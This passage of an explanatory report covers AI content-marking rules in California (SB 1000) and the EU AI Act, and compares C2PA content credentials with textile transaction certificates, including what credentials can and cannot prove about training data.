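California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and legislators soon rewrote it with SB 1000, which applied as soon as it passed on 30 September. The Act had covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, it now covers anyone who makes a generative system that Californians can use, with some exceptions, such as assistive technology until 2029.

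Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), developers must put a hidden mark in every image, video and sound recording that their systems create or substantially alter, as far as is technically feasible. The mark must include the developer's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the marks. They no longer have to give users the option of a visible label.

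SB 1000 requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A C2PA credential alone can't meet that standard because, as C2PA acknowledges, it offers no protection against complete removal. Developers will probably combine it with a watermark. An earlier amendment, described in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), requires large platforms to detect provenance data, show it to users and let them view or download it instead of stripping it out. Indicator rarely found platforms doing this.

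The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that this extra time did not apply to other duties, such as the one on companies that publish deepfakes.

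The EU law doesn't prescribe a technology. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced a voluntary code in June that sets out practical steps. IPTC (2026) reads the code's passages on signed metadata as referring to C2PA. Text will be the hardest content to mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, explains that C2PA metadata works for text only inside formats such as PDF, and that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks.

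Both laws concern what AI systems produce. A developer can mark every picture its system makes without disclosing anything about the pictures used to train that system.

### Compared with a transaction certificate

A C2PA credential does a similar job to the transaction certificate that accompanies a shipment of recycled yarn, although C2PA modelled its signatures on those used by secure websites and signed PDF files rather than on trade documents.

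| Question | Transaction certificate | Content credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | An outside certification body | The camera or program that made the file |
| What does the issuer check each time? | That the seller has enough certified material | Nothing outside the device, though some cameras test for a flat screen |
| What ties it to the goods? | A description and a quantity | A hash of the exact file |
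| Who can cancel it for everyone? | The scheme or a regulator, where buyers use a shared register | Nobody, because each validator decides what to check |
| What if it is missing? | The buyer may not sell the goods as certified | The file's origin is unknown |

The hash is an advantage, because a forger can't move the flood picture's credential to another picture without invalidating it. But credentials have no equivalent of the outside check that the textile schemes make for every shipment. In that respect they are closer to the suppliers' own declarations under ISCC PLUS.

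Certificates are difficult to cancel in both systems. Germany's regulator restored the suspect biofuel certificates that buyers already held. Nikon instead cancelled its honest customers' credentials along with the forged ones, but the cancellation took effect only in validators that checked for it.

Sellers of recycled yarn have to provide certification paperwork, and buyers treat yarn without it as ordinary yarn and pay the ordinary price. Buyers can't apply the same rule to photographs. Almost all genuine photographs lack a content credential, so a missing one proves nothing.

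### The case for helping honest publishers

Supporters answer that credentials can be useful without catching liars. Young and colleagues recall that Microsoft's original aim was to certify authentic media, so that news from a trusted source would reach the reader unaltered. A newspaper that signs its flood picture can prove, without the forger's cooperation, that a doctored version isn't its own. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the newspaper.

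Most of the objections above don't rule out this modest goal. It does require validators to reject bad certificates, because one fake image with a valid camera signature lets people doubt every photograph from that camera model. Young and colleagues accept that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results, and recommend that makers keep the signing process in a protected part of the camera's hardware. Since January 2026, C2PA's rules have also distinguished certificates by security level, though platforms haven't yet settled how to display the difference.

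Content credentials could also hurt honest people who don't have them. If readers come to expect a signature, a witness who films a flood on an old phone will look less credible than a newspaper. Young and colleagues worry about genuine media being discredited in this way. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic. For example, an attacker might use an AI tool to retouch one corner of a genuine photograph so that platforms label the whole picture as AI-made.

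### What credentials could add to a training-data claim

Content credentials are most practical at the start of the chain, when a developer collects files. If AI tools mark their output in the way California now requires, a stock library such as Adobe's could read the name of the tool's developer from each marked upload and reject or count the AI images. Contributors who wanted to sell AI images could remove the marks, so the count would be a minimum.

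Credentials are less helpful for checking licences. In the earlier example, 50,000 contributors each ticked a box to say that the photographs were their own. A camera's signature is evidence that a camera took the picture, which would exclude most AI images, but it is not evidence that the contributor owned the camera. A licence depends on who holds the rights, and C2PA moved that information out of its core format. If photographers added signed statements of identity, an auditor could contact fewer people.

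A credential for a finished model would work much like a signed AI bill of materials, and a company that fine-tunes the model could pass on the parent model's record. The credential would be no better than a bill of materials at revealing undeclared inputs.

A buyer could still borrow the recycling trade's rule that undocumented material doesn't count as certified. A company commissioning an image model might accept only photographs with a valid camera signature and a signed permission to train, and treat everything else as unlicensed. The developer would then have a segregated dataset that an auditor could check file by file. For a language model, the rule would exclude almost everything, because most of the training data is plain web text that can't hold an embedded credential.
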